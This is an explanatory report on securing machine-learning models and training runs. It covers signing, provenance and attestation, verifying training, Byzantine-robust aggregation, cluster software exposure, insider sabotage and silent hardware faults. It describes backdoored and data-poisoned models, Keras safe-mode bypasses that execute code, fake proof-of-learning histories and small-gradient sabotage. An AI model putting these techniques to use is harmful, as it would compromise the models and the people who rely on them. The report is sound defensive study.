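| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Parents of fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 child models |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

A reference in code doesn't prove that anyone ran the model, and the most frequently referenced model was one that Hugging Face made for automated testing. The figure for child models is probably too low, because it counts only models whose developers declared the parent. But those declared children had only 22,963 downloads in total, so the researchers found much more exposure through programs that load flagged models directly.

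One flagged model, a text sentiment classifier, had more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces, and developers had fine-tuned it into 24 other models. The scanner flagged it because its file uses pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads the file.

The researchers also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models. None of the patterns included a check on where the model came from or a step to make it safe, and some developers had switched on a setting that lets a model's repository run its own code. This suggests that most developers rely on default settings, though a search for common patterns could miss a few careful ones. The warnings appear on the model's page, and a program that downloads the model by name never displays that page.

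A developer can often remove the danger of a pickle file by saving the weights in safetensors, a format that stores numbers without executable code. Only four of the sentiment model's 24 children had moved to it. Converting a model would not remove a learned backdoor, because the backdoor is in the weights themselves.

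## What can signatures and build records prove about how a model was trained?

The developer of the general language model could make three claims about the files that the phishing company downloads: nobody has changed them since release, a particular training pipeline produced them, and that pipeline used particular data and settings. A digital signature is enough to check for changes. Showing which pipeline produced the files requires a signed record from a system that the developer's staff can't easily tamper with. Showing that the stated data and settings produced these weights usually requires repeating part of the training or trusting special hardware.

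### Has anyone changed the files?

An attacker who swaps a model's tokenizer can do as much damage as one who edits the weights. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, therefore wrote its model signing specification to cover all of a model's files together. Signing works as follows:

1. The software computes a hash of every file.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest. OpenSSF allows weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets in the same manifest.
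3. It signs the whole manifest, so that a single signature protects every file on the list.
4. It puts the manifest and the signature into one envelope, which avoids having two separate files, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
5. It adds whatever a user needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves the result next to the model. The model's own files stay exactly as they were.

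To verify the model, the phishing company's software hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature. It also has to check who signed, because an attacker can sign a model too. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives a command in which the user states whose signature to expect and which log-in provider confirmed that person's identity.

Hugging Face already let developers sign models with GPG, an older encryption tool, but Chaudhuri and colleagues report that few did, probably because managing a private key for years is tedious and easy to get wrong. Sigstore, a free signing service, can avoid this by using a temporary key that expires shortly after signing. It ties the signature to a log-in identity and records it in a public log. Companies that prefer to manage their own keys can use ordinary key pairs or certificates, according to OpenSSF,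 and *model-signing 1.1.1* lists support for keys stored on hardware devices as an optional extra.

In April 2025, Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer announced the first stable version of the signing library (Google, 2025). OpenSSF has since integrated signing into two model hubs, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) sets out maturity levels for other organisations and describes NVIDIA's experience. Publishers can evidently fit signing into their release process, but a signature only protects users whose software checks it.

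The timing of the signature also matters. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them on NGC. If an intruder altered the weights after training but before signing, the signature would still be valid, as it was for the SolarWinds updates. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore distinguish the person who trains a model from the one who publishes it, and prefer to sign as early as possible. For long runs on shared machines, they recommend signing every checkpoint so that nobody can make an interrupted run resume from a corrupted one. Their library left this off by default because checkpoints can be huge and signing them causes delays.

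Even a model that was intact when it arrived can change in storage. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's models, and argue that software should ideally check a model every time it loads. This can be slow. Hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor (CPU). Their system, Sentry, hashes the model on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run it. Its fastest method was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU. The highest figure is for SHA-3, a newer hash function, but with SHA-256 the gain on the same GPU was at most 30 times, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256.

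Sentry also checks training data while a model trains on it. A Merkle root would be awkward here because it depends on the order of the items, and training programs shuffle them. Sentry instead adds up the items' hashes, which gives the same result in any order. Suppose three e-mails have the hashes 7, 12 and 5, much shorter than real ones, and Sentry keeps only the remainder after dividing their sum by 16. The sum is 24 and the remainder is 8, whichever e-mail comes first. However, Sentry can compare the total with the signed value only after it has read the whole dataset. By then the model has trained on any altered e-mail, and the company would have to discard that part of the run.

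### Why can a signed file still be harmful?

A signature shows who approved a file, but that person may have approved something dangerous. The simplest example is a file that runs code as soon as someone loads it.

Many models are stored in pickle, a Python format. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and an instruction can call a Python function with given arguments. A normal file might call the function that creates a table of numbers, but a malicious one can call the function that runs operating-system commands, and Python runs them while loading the file, before the user has looked at the weights. A safetensors file contains no code, so the user has to get the code for the model's architecture separately. If that code comes from the same unknown source, it could be malicious too.

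Some developers have tried to make a format that holds the complete model and is safe to load. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined two of these attempts, the "safe mode" of the deep-learning library Keras and a library called Skops. Both describe the model in JSON, a plain text format that contains no code, but the researchers found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run any code the attacker chose.

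In one attack on Keras, the researchers edited the list of the model's layers and entered the name of a Python function that runs commands. Keras imported the function and ran it during loading. The maintainers then limited imports to trusted modules, most of them Keras's own. The researchers bypassed this limit with a model that called one of Keras's internal functions to switch off safe mode. They also found that Keras ignored the safe-mode setting without warning for files in an older format. Google's security team at first declined to fix this and told them that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code", but the Keras maintainers later fixed it.

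Scanners caught some of these attacks. Several weeks after the flaws became public, the researchers uploaded an example of each attack to Hugging Face, with its permission. Hugging Face labelled three "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and one scan never finished. The two "Safe" files were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. A harmless Keras model with a custom layer that did nothing also got the label "Unsafe".

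Users seem to trust such labels more than they should. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people who had shared or loaded models to rate from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running certain lines of code. The average was 4.5 with Keras's safe mode off and 7.8 with it on. The survey was small, but the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

A careful developer can avoid these attacks by releasing signed weights in safetensors and using reviewed architecture code. Neither measure affects a learned backdoor. To find its cause, an investigator needs to know how the developer made the weights.

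### Which pipeline produced the model?

SLSA is a specification for proving how software was built, and Chaudhuri and colleagues propose applying it to models by treating the training run as the build. Suppose the phishing company fine-tunes its filter on a cloud service. At SLSA level 1, the company could invent its account of the run. At level 3, the cloud service writes and signs the record, and keeps its signing key where the company's training code can't reach it. A customer who trusts the cloud service then doesn't have to trust the company's account.

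In 2024, Google was beginning to sign records that tied each model to the service account its training program ran under. An insider who overwrote the weights would not be able to produce a matching record. These records did not yet cover the training data, which Google planned to add later.

The higher levels are hard to reach for training because it can occupy specialised processors for weeks and is difficult to isolate. The system that writes the record must also be outside the control of whoever started the job. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that developers need shared, ready-made training programs that work with GPUs and similar chips.

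They describe several ways to find out what a training run read:

- Developers can add logging to the libraries that load data and save checkpoints, but a program that reads a file some other way leaves no entry.
- They can search the storage system's own logs, which record every file access, but it is often hard to tell which dataset or model a low-level entry refers to.
- They can run the job in a sandbox that blocks every input missing from an approved list. This gives the most reliable record, but the organisation has to make every team use it.

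*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) adds protection against the cloud service itself. It runs the training pipeline in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor isolates even from the people who operate the machine. The processor hashes the software before the run. Atlas then hashes every input and output, records the steps in between, and signs the record with a key from the protected environment. The result is an attestation, a signed statement of how a particular step was carried out and on which inputs.

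Each attestation also contains the hashes of the attestations for its inputs. A customer who received the phishing filter could therefore check the fine-tuning step and trace it back to the general model and that model's data, if everyone along the way had used the system. Atlas stores the attestations in a public-style log built as a Merkle tree, which makes it easy to detect if someone later removes or rewrites an entry.

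Spoczynski and colleagues, who work at Intel, tested Atlas by fine-tuning two fairly small language models. Training took less than 8% longer, mainly because of the time needed to produce the records, though they call these measurements preliminary. Atlas protects data moving between the main processor and a GPU, but it does not yet attest what happens on the GPU, where most of the computation for training a large model takes place. They leave attesting GPU work and training across several machines for later.

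Someone also has to act on the records. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate that every model must pass before a company trains on it or puts it into service. The supplier would sign claims about the data, code, software versions, settings and machines used to produce the model, and about its file format and scan results. The gate would admit the model, block it or hold it for a person to examine. If the phishing company downloaded an unsigned model in pickle format, for example, the gate would hold it and report what was missing to the staff.

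The table compares the three proposals.

| Proposal | What it attests | Measured overhead | What its developers have not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry | Models and data match what their providers signed when they load onto the GPU | Checking data took 13% of data-processing time for images and 5% for text, with small batches | Models above 1.6 billion weights, and GPUs from makers other than NVIDIA |
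| Atlas | A measured pipeline turned these inputs into these outputs | Under 8% of training time | Attestation of GPUs, and training on several machines |
| *Attesting LLM Pipelines* | The supplier signed a set of claims about training and release | None reported, only a plan to measure it | The gate itself, including how often it would hold harmless models |

Sentry has the most thorough measurements but makes the narrowest claim, since it checks files without recording how they were made. Atlas comes closest to proving how a model was trained. But even a perfect attestation could refer to a dataset with wrong labels, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that subtle backdoors may get past their gate.

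### Why does training rarely give the same weights twice?

A customer who distrusts the build record for the log-in library can rebuild the package and compare hashes. Retraining a model is a less reliable check, because two runs that both follow the training record can easily end with different weights.

Some of the causes are easy to remove. Training starts from random weights and shuffles its data, so a second run needs the same random seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices. It also needs the same software and the same data in the same order. A developer can record all of this.

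Rounding is a harder problem. A common 32-bit format for numbers keeps only 24 binary digits of precision. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but beyond that only every second one. The number 2²⁴ + 1 falls exactly halfway between two available values, and the standard rule rounds it down to 2²⁴. The result of adding three numbers can then depend on where one starts:

(2²⁴ + 1) + 1 = 2²⁴

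2²⁴ + (1 + 1) = 2²⁴ + 2

In the first line, the computer adds each 1 separately and rounds it away. In the second, it adds the two 1s together first, and their sum is large enough not to be lost to rounding.

To compute a gradient, a GPU adds up contributions from many examples. It splits the sum into thousands of small calculations that run at the same time, and may combine the results in whatever order they finish. A different type of GPU or a new version of the software may split the sum differently. The resulting differences in the gradient are usually tiny, but each one slightly changes the weights, which changes the next gradient, and so on for the rest of the run. Some training software has settings that fix the order, but they usually slow training and don't guarantee the same result on a different type of GPU.

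If even one weight differs in its last digit, the hashes won't match, so a mismatch doesn't show that the developer lied. The person checking can either accept small differences or find a way to eliminate them.

### Can someone check a training run by sampling it?

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues chose to accept small differences in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer saves checkpoints throughout the run, along with the settings, hashes of the data and a list of which examples it used in each step. A verifier then picks some stretches between checkpoints and repeats them. If W is the checkpoint the developer saved at the end of a stretch and W′ is the verifier's own result, the verifier accepts the stretch when

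distance(W, W′) ≤ δ

where δ (delta) is a tolerance large enough to cover honest rounding differences. Because the verifier restarts from a saved checkpoint each time, these differences have little time to grow.

If the run has 1,000 equal stretches and the verifier repeats ten of them, the check takes about 1% of the original training compute. Storage can be the bigger burden. For a model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each, one checkpoint takes up 14 gigabytes and 1,000 take up 14 terabytes, not counting the other data needed to resume training.

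The method was meant to ensure that faking a training history took at least as much computation as real training. Other researchers soon found ways to fake one with less. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Zhang, Liu and colleagues made up checkpoints that led to an existing model, then slightly altered the training examples so that training on them appeared to produce each checkpoint from the one before. Fang, Jia and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original method, described further attacks in *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023).

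One weakness is that a thief can exploit the tolerance. Suppose he has stolen a model with a single weight, w = 0.9, and wants to show that he trained it from a starting value of 0.1. The tolerance is 0.01. He writes down 100 checkpoints, each 0.008 higher than the one before, and claims to have used a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, the weight hardly moves. Her result is about 0.008 below his checkpoint, which is within the tolerance, so she accepts it. She could reject such a strange learning rate or choose a smaller tolerance, but if the tolerance is too small, she will also reject honest developers.

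*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes another way to check a developer's claims about training data. The developer must first commit to a random seed in a way that stops it from trying many seeds and picking a convenient one. The check then works because a model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen. Suppose the loss on one e-mail falls from 2.9 to 2.6 between two checkpoints, while the loss on similar e-mails outside the training set falls only to 2.85. The model probably trained on that e-mail between those checkpoints. If a developer claims to have used a batch of data and there is no such effect, the claim is doubtful.

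This takes much less computation than training again because the verifier only has to run the checkpoints on the data. In the researchers' experiments, their checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. But the verifier needs to see the data and the checkpoints, which a commercial developer may not want to share.

Both approaches are better suited to catching a largely invented history than a small addition to a real one. The gibberish backdoor, for example, needed only 250 poisoned documents. If a dishonest developer put all of them into one of the 1,000 stretches, a verifier who repeated ten random stretches would have a 1% chance of choosing it. If the developer spread them over 250 stretches, the chance of choosing at least one would rise to

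1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

But each of these stretches would contain only one undeclared document, and its effect on the weights might be smaller than the tolerance. The test of recently seen examples might not help either, because a verifier can only run it on documents she knows about.

### Can a second run match exactly?

If there were no rounding differences, the verifier could set the tolerance to zero, and a single undeclared document would normally show up. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh describe one way to remove these differences in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The developer and an auditor both calculate with more digits than they need and round after each intermediate step, which usually makes their results match. In decimal, for example, if one GPU gets 0.37412 and the other 0.37415, both round to 0.37.

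The exception is a value close to a rounding boundary. If the results are 0.374999 and 0.375001, one machine rounds down to 0.37 and the other up to 0.38. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million.

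The extra digits slow down the calculation, the log takes up storage, and the auditor has to repeat the whole run. The method is "optimistic" because customers accept the model unless an auditor objects, so they depend on at least one honest auditor with the data and enough computing power. Repeating the run might be affordable for a small model, but few organisations could do so for a leading language model, and most of those are its developer's competitors.

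In *Verde* (2025), Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues consider a customer who can't repeat the training run and doesn't trust any single provider. The customer gives the same job to two or more providers and accepts the results if they agree. If they differ, a referee looks for the first step where the two runs disagree. The referee compares hashes of the runs at the halfway point, then does the same within whichever half contains the first difference, and so on until one step is left. For a run of a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons. The referee then narrows the dispute to one operation within that step and reruns only that operation.

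For this to work, two honest providers must get exactly the same result. The researchers wrote a library that fixes the order of additions on every type of hardware, but this gives up some of the methods that make each GPU fast. The customer also has to pay for at least two complete runs. The result is reliable only if at least one provider is honest, because if all of them colluded, they would return the same wrong answer and no dispute would arise.

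Cryptographic proofs can also show that a computation was correct without anyone repeating it, but Srivastava and colleagues consider these proof systems difficult to scale to real training runs.

### Can trusted hardware take the place of a second run?

With trusted hardware, the processor attests that a particular program ran on particular data and produced particular weights, as in Atlas. Nobody has to repeat the training, so rounding differences don't matter. The data can stay secret because the verifier sees only its hash. Some cryptographic proofs can also hide the data, but anyone who repeats all or part of a run needs access to the data.

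In exchange, the verifier has to trust the chip and its maker. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the hardware has no known flaws, and they exclude physical attacks and side channels, which reveal secrets through signs such as timing or power use. These assumptions are reasonable when the phishing company rents machines and worries about a dishonest employee at the cloud provider. They are less reassuring when an outsider wants to check the claims of a large developer that trains a model in its own data centre, because the developer has physical access to the machines and plenty of time to tamper with them.

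GPUs are starting to support the same kind of protection, and according to Gan and Ghodsi, NVIDIA offers it on its Hopper and Blackwell generations. For a large model, though, many GPUs would have to attest their work and confirm that the messages they exchanged were genuine, which Atlas leaves as an open problem.

| Method | Main cost | What the verifier has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Storing checkpoints and repeating a sample | Small differences are innocent |
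| Choi and colleagues' tests | Storing checkpoints and running them on the data | The developer can't fake the signs of recent training |
| Controlled rounding | Slower arithmetic and a complete second run | An honest auditor has the data and repeats the run |
| Verde | At least two complete runs, with slower operations | At least one provider is honest |
| Trusted hardware | Under 8% extra time in Atlas's small tests | The chip is sound and nobody has attacked it physically |

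The phishing company could realistically use several of these methods for its own fine-tuning. The run is short, so a customer's auditor could repeat all of it if the company kept the e-mails, settings and starting weights. An exact match would prove that the company fine-tuned the filter as it claimed, but not how the other developer trained the general model, because the auditor would take that model's weights as given.

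## What does a training run spread over thousands of processors have to trust?

An auditor could repeat the phishing company's fine-tuning on a few GPUs. The developer of the general model may have used thousands of GPUs for months, each depending on numbers that other GPUs had calculated. The SSDF's AI profile contains no task for checking those numbers, although one false value can spread to the whole model.

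### How do processors share the work?

Developers split a training run in three main ways, and large runs usually combine them.

- **Data parallelism:** each worker, which may be one GPU or a group of them, holds a complete copy of the model and processes different examples. After each step the workers average their gradients, so every copy makes the same update.
- **Tensor parallelism:** several GPUs divide the calculations inside each layer of the model. They exchange partial results many times per step, so developers usually keep them in one machine, where connections are fastest.
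- **Pipeline parallelism:** each machine holds a few consecutive layers and passes its output to the machine with the next ones.

The damage a wrong value does depends on the arrangement. Under data parallelism, it is averaged with the results of other workers doing comparable work at the same time. Under the other two arrangements, the next GPU uses it in its own calculations, and there is normally no second result to compare it with.

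Workers combine their gradients through an operation called all-reduce. In a common version, they form a ring. With four workers it goes like this:

1. Each worker cuts its gradient into four pieces.
2. Each passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own version of that piece and passes the sum on. After three rounds, each worker holds the complete total for one piece.
3. The workers pass the finished totals around the ring for three more rounds, until all of them have all four.
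4. Each worker divides the totals by four to get the average.

With n workers, each one sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the gradient, which is always less than double. For a model with 7 billion weights and two bytes per gradient value, each worker sends 21 gigabytes per step when there are four workers, and less than 28 gigabytes however many there are. The method therefore suits very large networks. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, describes networks that connect tens of thousands of AI chips.

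Workers in the ring pass on running totals instead of individual gradients. This makes the ring efficient, but it also means that no worker can tell what another contributed, and any worker could alter a total before passing it on.

### Can honest workers outvote a malicious one?

Suppose four workers calculate the gradient for a single weight. Three honest ones get 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, and a malicious one sends −7. The average is

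(1.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 − 7) ÷ 4 = −1

The honest average was +1, so every copy of the model now moves the weight by the correct amount but in the opposite direction. The attacker could have produced any other average t by sending 4t − 3.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that this weakness affects every rule that combines gradients by adding them in fixed proportions. Such a rule can't tolerate even one "Byzantine" worker, the usual term for a participant that may send anything, from random errors to carefully chosen false values.

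The median does better here. The middle two of the four values are 0.8 and 1.0, so the median is 0.9, close to the honest workers' average. For a real model, the workers would take the median separately for each weight.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed another rule, Krum, which selects the gradient closest to its neighbours. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a slightly adapted version for n workers, of which at most f are malicious. Each gradient's score is the sum of its squared distances to the n − f nearest gradients, counting itself at distance zero. The rule uses the gradient with the lowest score and discards the rest. Here n is 4 and f is 1, so each score adds the squared distances to the two nearest other gradients.

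| Gradient | Squared distances to the two nearest others | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.04 + 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 1.2 | 0.04 + 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 + 0.16 | 0.20 |
| −7 | 60.84 + 64 | 124.84 |

According to *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), a rule such as Krum, which selects one result from those the workers send, can at best tolerate malicious workers that make up less than half of the total. If half the workers agree on one answer and half on another, no rule can tell from the numbers alone which half is lying.

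These rules require a lot of computation. Krum compares every pair of workers across every weight, so doubling the number of workers roughly quadruples the comparisons. A run with 1,000 workers has 499,500 pairs. Neither Krum nor the median can work from running totals, so the developer also has to replace the ordinary all-reduce. Krum also discards most of the honest workers' gradients. Each gradient is a noisy estimate based on a few examples, and averaging reduces the noise. A variant called Multi-Krum recovers part of this benefit by averaging several of the lowest-scoring gradients.

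#### Small lies

An attacker can also avoid extreme values. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two malicious ones of −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1. That value came from an honest worker, but its sign is opposite to that of the honest average, because the honest workers disagreed and the malicious values moved the median to the lowest honest gradient.

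Krum would reject −4 and −2, so the paper's attackers instead send a small negative multiple of the honest average. If both send −0.01, each has one identical neighbour and another 0.09 away, which gives it a score of 0.0081. The lowest honest score is 0.0162, so Krum selects −0.01. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.0005 when it should have fallen by 0.005. Each step does very little harm, but if the attackers repeat this, the model stops learning and slowly gets worse.

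The attack works when honest gradients vary a lot compared with their average. It probably becomes easier late in training, when the average gradient is often small but individual batches still differ. The proof against Krum also requires attackers to see all the honest gradients, which is a strong assumption for someone who controls only a few machines.

For a developer with its own data centre, the limit of one half may be the larger problem, because an intruder who steals an administrator's password may control every worker, along with the stored checkpoints. Researchers call this family of rules robust aggregation, and it makes more sense when the machines belong to different people. It also can't help with a worker that correctly calculates gradients from poisoned data.

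### What do the makers of training software take for granted?

Most developers use ordinary all-reduce and keep attackers off the network instead, and their software leaves them little choice. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with version 2.6.0, states that its distributed features are for internal communication only. For speed, these features send messages unencrypted and without checking authorisation. They accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive, so anyone who can reach the network can run code with the privileges of the person who started the training.

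The maintainers don't regard this as a vulnerability. Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* entry classed a reported flaw in PyTorch's distributed code as a non-issue because the documentation restricts the feature to internal use. Programs built on PyTorch also assume internal use. The developers of vLLM, which runs finished language models for users, call the behaviour known and intentional and advise people to put the internal connections behind a firewall.

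This design is defensible because encrypting and checking every message could slow down a process that exchanges gigabytes at each step, and may add little for a developer whose network is properly sealed. But one mistake in the firewall removes all the protection at once.

Many users of Ray, a framework for running programs across a cluster of machines, made that mistake. Ray's *Security* page explains that Ray is meant to run trusted code on a safe network and that users must enforce isolation outside the cluster. Anyone who can reach Ray's job-submission service can run any code on the cluster.

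In March 2024, the security company Oligo disclosed ShadowRay, a campaign against Ray servers that their owners had left open to the internet. According to Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), the attackers broke into thousands of servers, mined cryptocurrency on them, and stole passwords, keys and data from AI work in progress. In November 2025, Oligo reported a new campaign, which may have been active since September 2024, by different attackers who also mined cryptocurrency and used Ray's own features to spread.

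Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet in 2025, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. It confirmed that only some of them were vulnerable or already under an attacker's control, and some of the others were decoys. Oligo sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them. It describes attackers stealing computing power and data, not altering models, but an intruder who can run code on every machine in a cluster could also change the training script or the weights.

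Ray's developers disputed that the open job service was a flaw, since they had never intended it for use on an open network. A company could carefully follow the SSDF's "Respond to Vulnerabilities" group of practices, find the issue in a public catalogue, and still have no fixed version of Ray to upgrade to.

In version 2.52, Ray's developers added a token, a shared secret that a machine must present to join or use the cluster. Ray turns this on by default for local clusters in version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61. The token never expires, and Ray sends it unencrypted unless users set up encryption. The developers still tell users to isolate the network.

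Isolation can also fail without a mistake in the firewall. In August 2026, CISA warned that attackers were exploiting another Ray flaw, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution*. If a developer visited a malicious website, it could run code through the copy of Ray on her machine without her knowledge, and an attacker could then reach other Ray installations nearby. This can work even if the network accepts no incoming connections, because the developer's browser is already inside it. CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the fix, which had been available in version 2.52.

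### Sabotage by an employee

Some attackers are insiders who already have access to the network. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. Social media users claimed that he had disrupted work on more than 8,000 GPUs and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected.

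The company's statement establishes that an insider carried out the sabotage. Its scale is less certain, because the larger figures came from anonymous posts and ByteDance had an interest in playing them down. The detailed online accounts of his method were also rumour.

An intern on a shared cluster has a legitimate account, so encryption and an isolated network wouldn't block his connections. Separate permissions for each project, and a second person's approval for changes to shared code, would do more to limit the damage one person can do. A log he can't edit would help the company find out what he did.

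### How often do chips give wrong answers?

A processor can produce a wrong result without raising an error, even if nobody has tampered with it. This is called silent data corruption. According to Guo and Tomlinson, many defective chips now get through manufacturers' tests. Some fail only under certain conditions, such as a particular temperature or workload, or only after long use.

The best-known rates of silent data corruption come from Meta and Google. Meta reported that it caused six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Both figures are cited in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025).

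Meta's figure works out at one interruption every nine days. Its largest Llama 3 model used about 16,000 GPUs, so if they all ran throughout, the rate was one per

16,000 × 54 ÷ 6 = 144,000 GPU-days

or about 400 years of work by a single GPU. The team behind the log-in library could run its build server for decades without meeting such a fault, but a large training run should expect several. Both figures are also likely to be too low, because Meta counted only corruption that interrupted the job and that someone then identified, and nobody can include errors that went unnoticed.

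#### Training on faulty machines

Most earlier research used software to simulate hardware faults. Ma and colleagues instead obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they gave wrong results. They paired each one with a healthy machine and ran the same training on both, using a compiler that fixed the order of every operation. Any two healthy machines gave identical results, so every difference came from the faulty hardware.

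The machines' error rates varied widely. In a test of individual calculations, three machines made no errors, others got fewer than one in a hundred million values wrong, and the worst got about 2.9% wrong in one type of calculation. Errors came in bursts, and some wrong values were off by more than a hundred times the correct value.

The researchers then compared whole gradients after each step. The measure was

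‖g′ − g‖ ÷ ‖g‖

where g is the gradient from the healthy machine, g′ is the one from the faulty machine, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a gradient when all its values are treated as one long arrow. The highest figure for any machine at any step was 5.1%, which is small compared with the ordinary noise from using different batches.

When the researchers let the errors accumulate, the faulty machines' weights slowly drifted away from those of the healthy machine. The loss stayed almost identical, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the problem. One machine calculated correctly for 450 steps before it began to drift.

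This kind of drift doesn't always make a model worse. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on sets of multiple-choice questions, most models from faulty machines answered about as well as those from healthy ones. Their answers also differed from the healthy model's no more than they would after reshuffling the training data. But on one set of questions, the loss on one faulty machine jumped near the end of training, and the finished model got every question wrong, while the healthy machine's model got 90.8% right.

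Each of these runs used only one faulty machine. In a large run, that machine's gradients would be averaged with those of many healthy ones, which would dilute most errors. But the researchers' checks may have kept some faults from showing up. One machine made errors at every step when the researchers compared results once per step, but very few when they compared results after each part of a calculation. The researchers think the extra checks kept the processors less busy, and so less likely to fail.

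Even harmless drift makes a training run harder to verify, because an auditor who demands identical weights would reject an honest developer with a faulty GPU.

#### Catching the errors

One old technique is to add checksums to the tables of numbers that a model multiplies. The program calculates what the totals of the result should be before multiplying, then compares them with the actual totals. Ma and colleagues found that this didn't reliably catch the errors on their machines, and concluded that repeating calculations may be the best option.

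One proposal is to have a spare group of GPUs repeat the work of a different data-parallel group at each step. If the two gradients differ, something has gone wrong. With 100 groups, the spare adds about 1% to the hardware and can check each group once every 100 steps. It would soon catch a machine that errs at every step, but if a machine errs at only one step in a hundred thousand, the spare has a 1% chance of checking it at that step. Google's engineers took a similar approach when training Gemini, running tests on standby machines.

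Another option is to flag potentially harmful updates and recalculate only the latest step when one appears. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) tested this in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* by injecting faults into models with up to 1.3 billion weights, and found that it effectively limited the damage.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined which calculations most need protection. Errors had lasting effects on training when they occurred in the step that works out how much each word should influence the others. The system repeats the calculations in that step and monitors the rest with lighter checks. It kept training close to normal for two models with about a billion weights or fewer, and slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

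These overheads are low, but both teams injected the faults themselves, and Ma and colleagues warn that simulated faults may differ from real ones. Systems that look for suspicious updates are also best at catching large errors, so they may miss a sabotaged gradient like those in *Fall of Empires*, which is small on purpose.

### How could a developer tell a fault from sabotage?

If one machine's gradient doesn't match the spare group's, the developer first repeats the calculation on both machines and on a third, using the same weights, data and code. Several clues can then help.

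| What the developer finds | A fault is more likely if | Sabotage is more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Where the error occurs | It stays with one chip, even after a clean reinstallation | It moves with a user account, a program or a file |
| Stress tests | The machine fails them | The machine passes them |
| Software | Its hash matches the approved version | Somebody has changed it |
| Pattern of errors | They have no useful purpose | They keep pushing the model towards a particular behaviour |

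No single clue shows whether an error was accidental or deliberate. Intermittent faults can disappear during tests, as with the machine that ran correctly for 450 steps. A saboteur could also imitate random errors. Guo and Tomlinson mention research in which attackers damaged a model through the GPU's memory, using a method related to Rowhammer, where rapid access to some memory cells changes the contents of their neighbours. The immediate result is a wrong number in memory, much like one caused by a natural fault.

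Malicious firmware is another complication. Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls a device, and it can survive a reinstallation of the operating system. An error that stays with one machine after a reinstallation could therefore still be sabotage.

The developer doesn't need the answer straight away. In either case, it should take the machine out of the run and return to a checkpoint from before the trouble started. But it should keep the machine and its logs until someone has investigated, because routine repair could destroy the evidence. Also, if a person was responsible, replacing the GPU would leave that person with access.

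### What do existing standards say about training clusters?

NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and look for threats that the older guidance doesn't cover.

| Threat | What the draft recommends or describes |
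|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | Checks in software, hardware screening and redundant data |
| Insiders who steal, sabotage or accidentally expose models and data | Monitoring, repeated authentication, and human approval for critical actions |
| Training across several data centres, where attackers may intercept or alter traffic | No specific remedy in that section, though general advice on authentication applies |
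| Firmware that attackers have altered | A tamper-resistant chip that verifies software before it runs |
| Frequent hardware failures | Checkpoints, spare hardware, and recalculation of only the lost or damaged part of a step |

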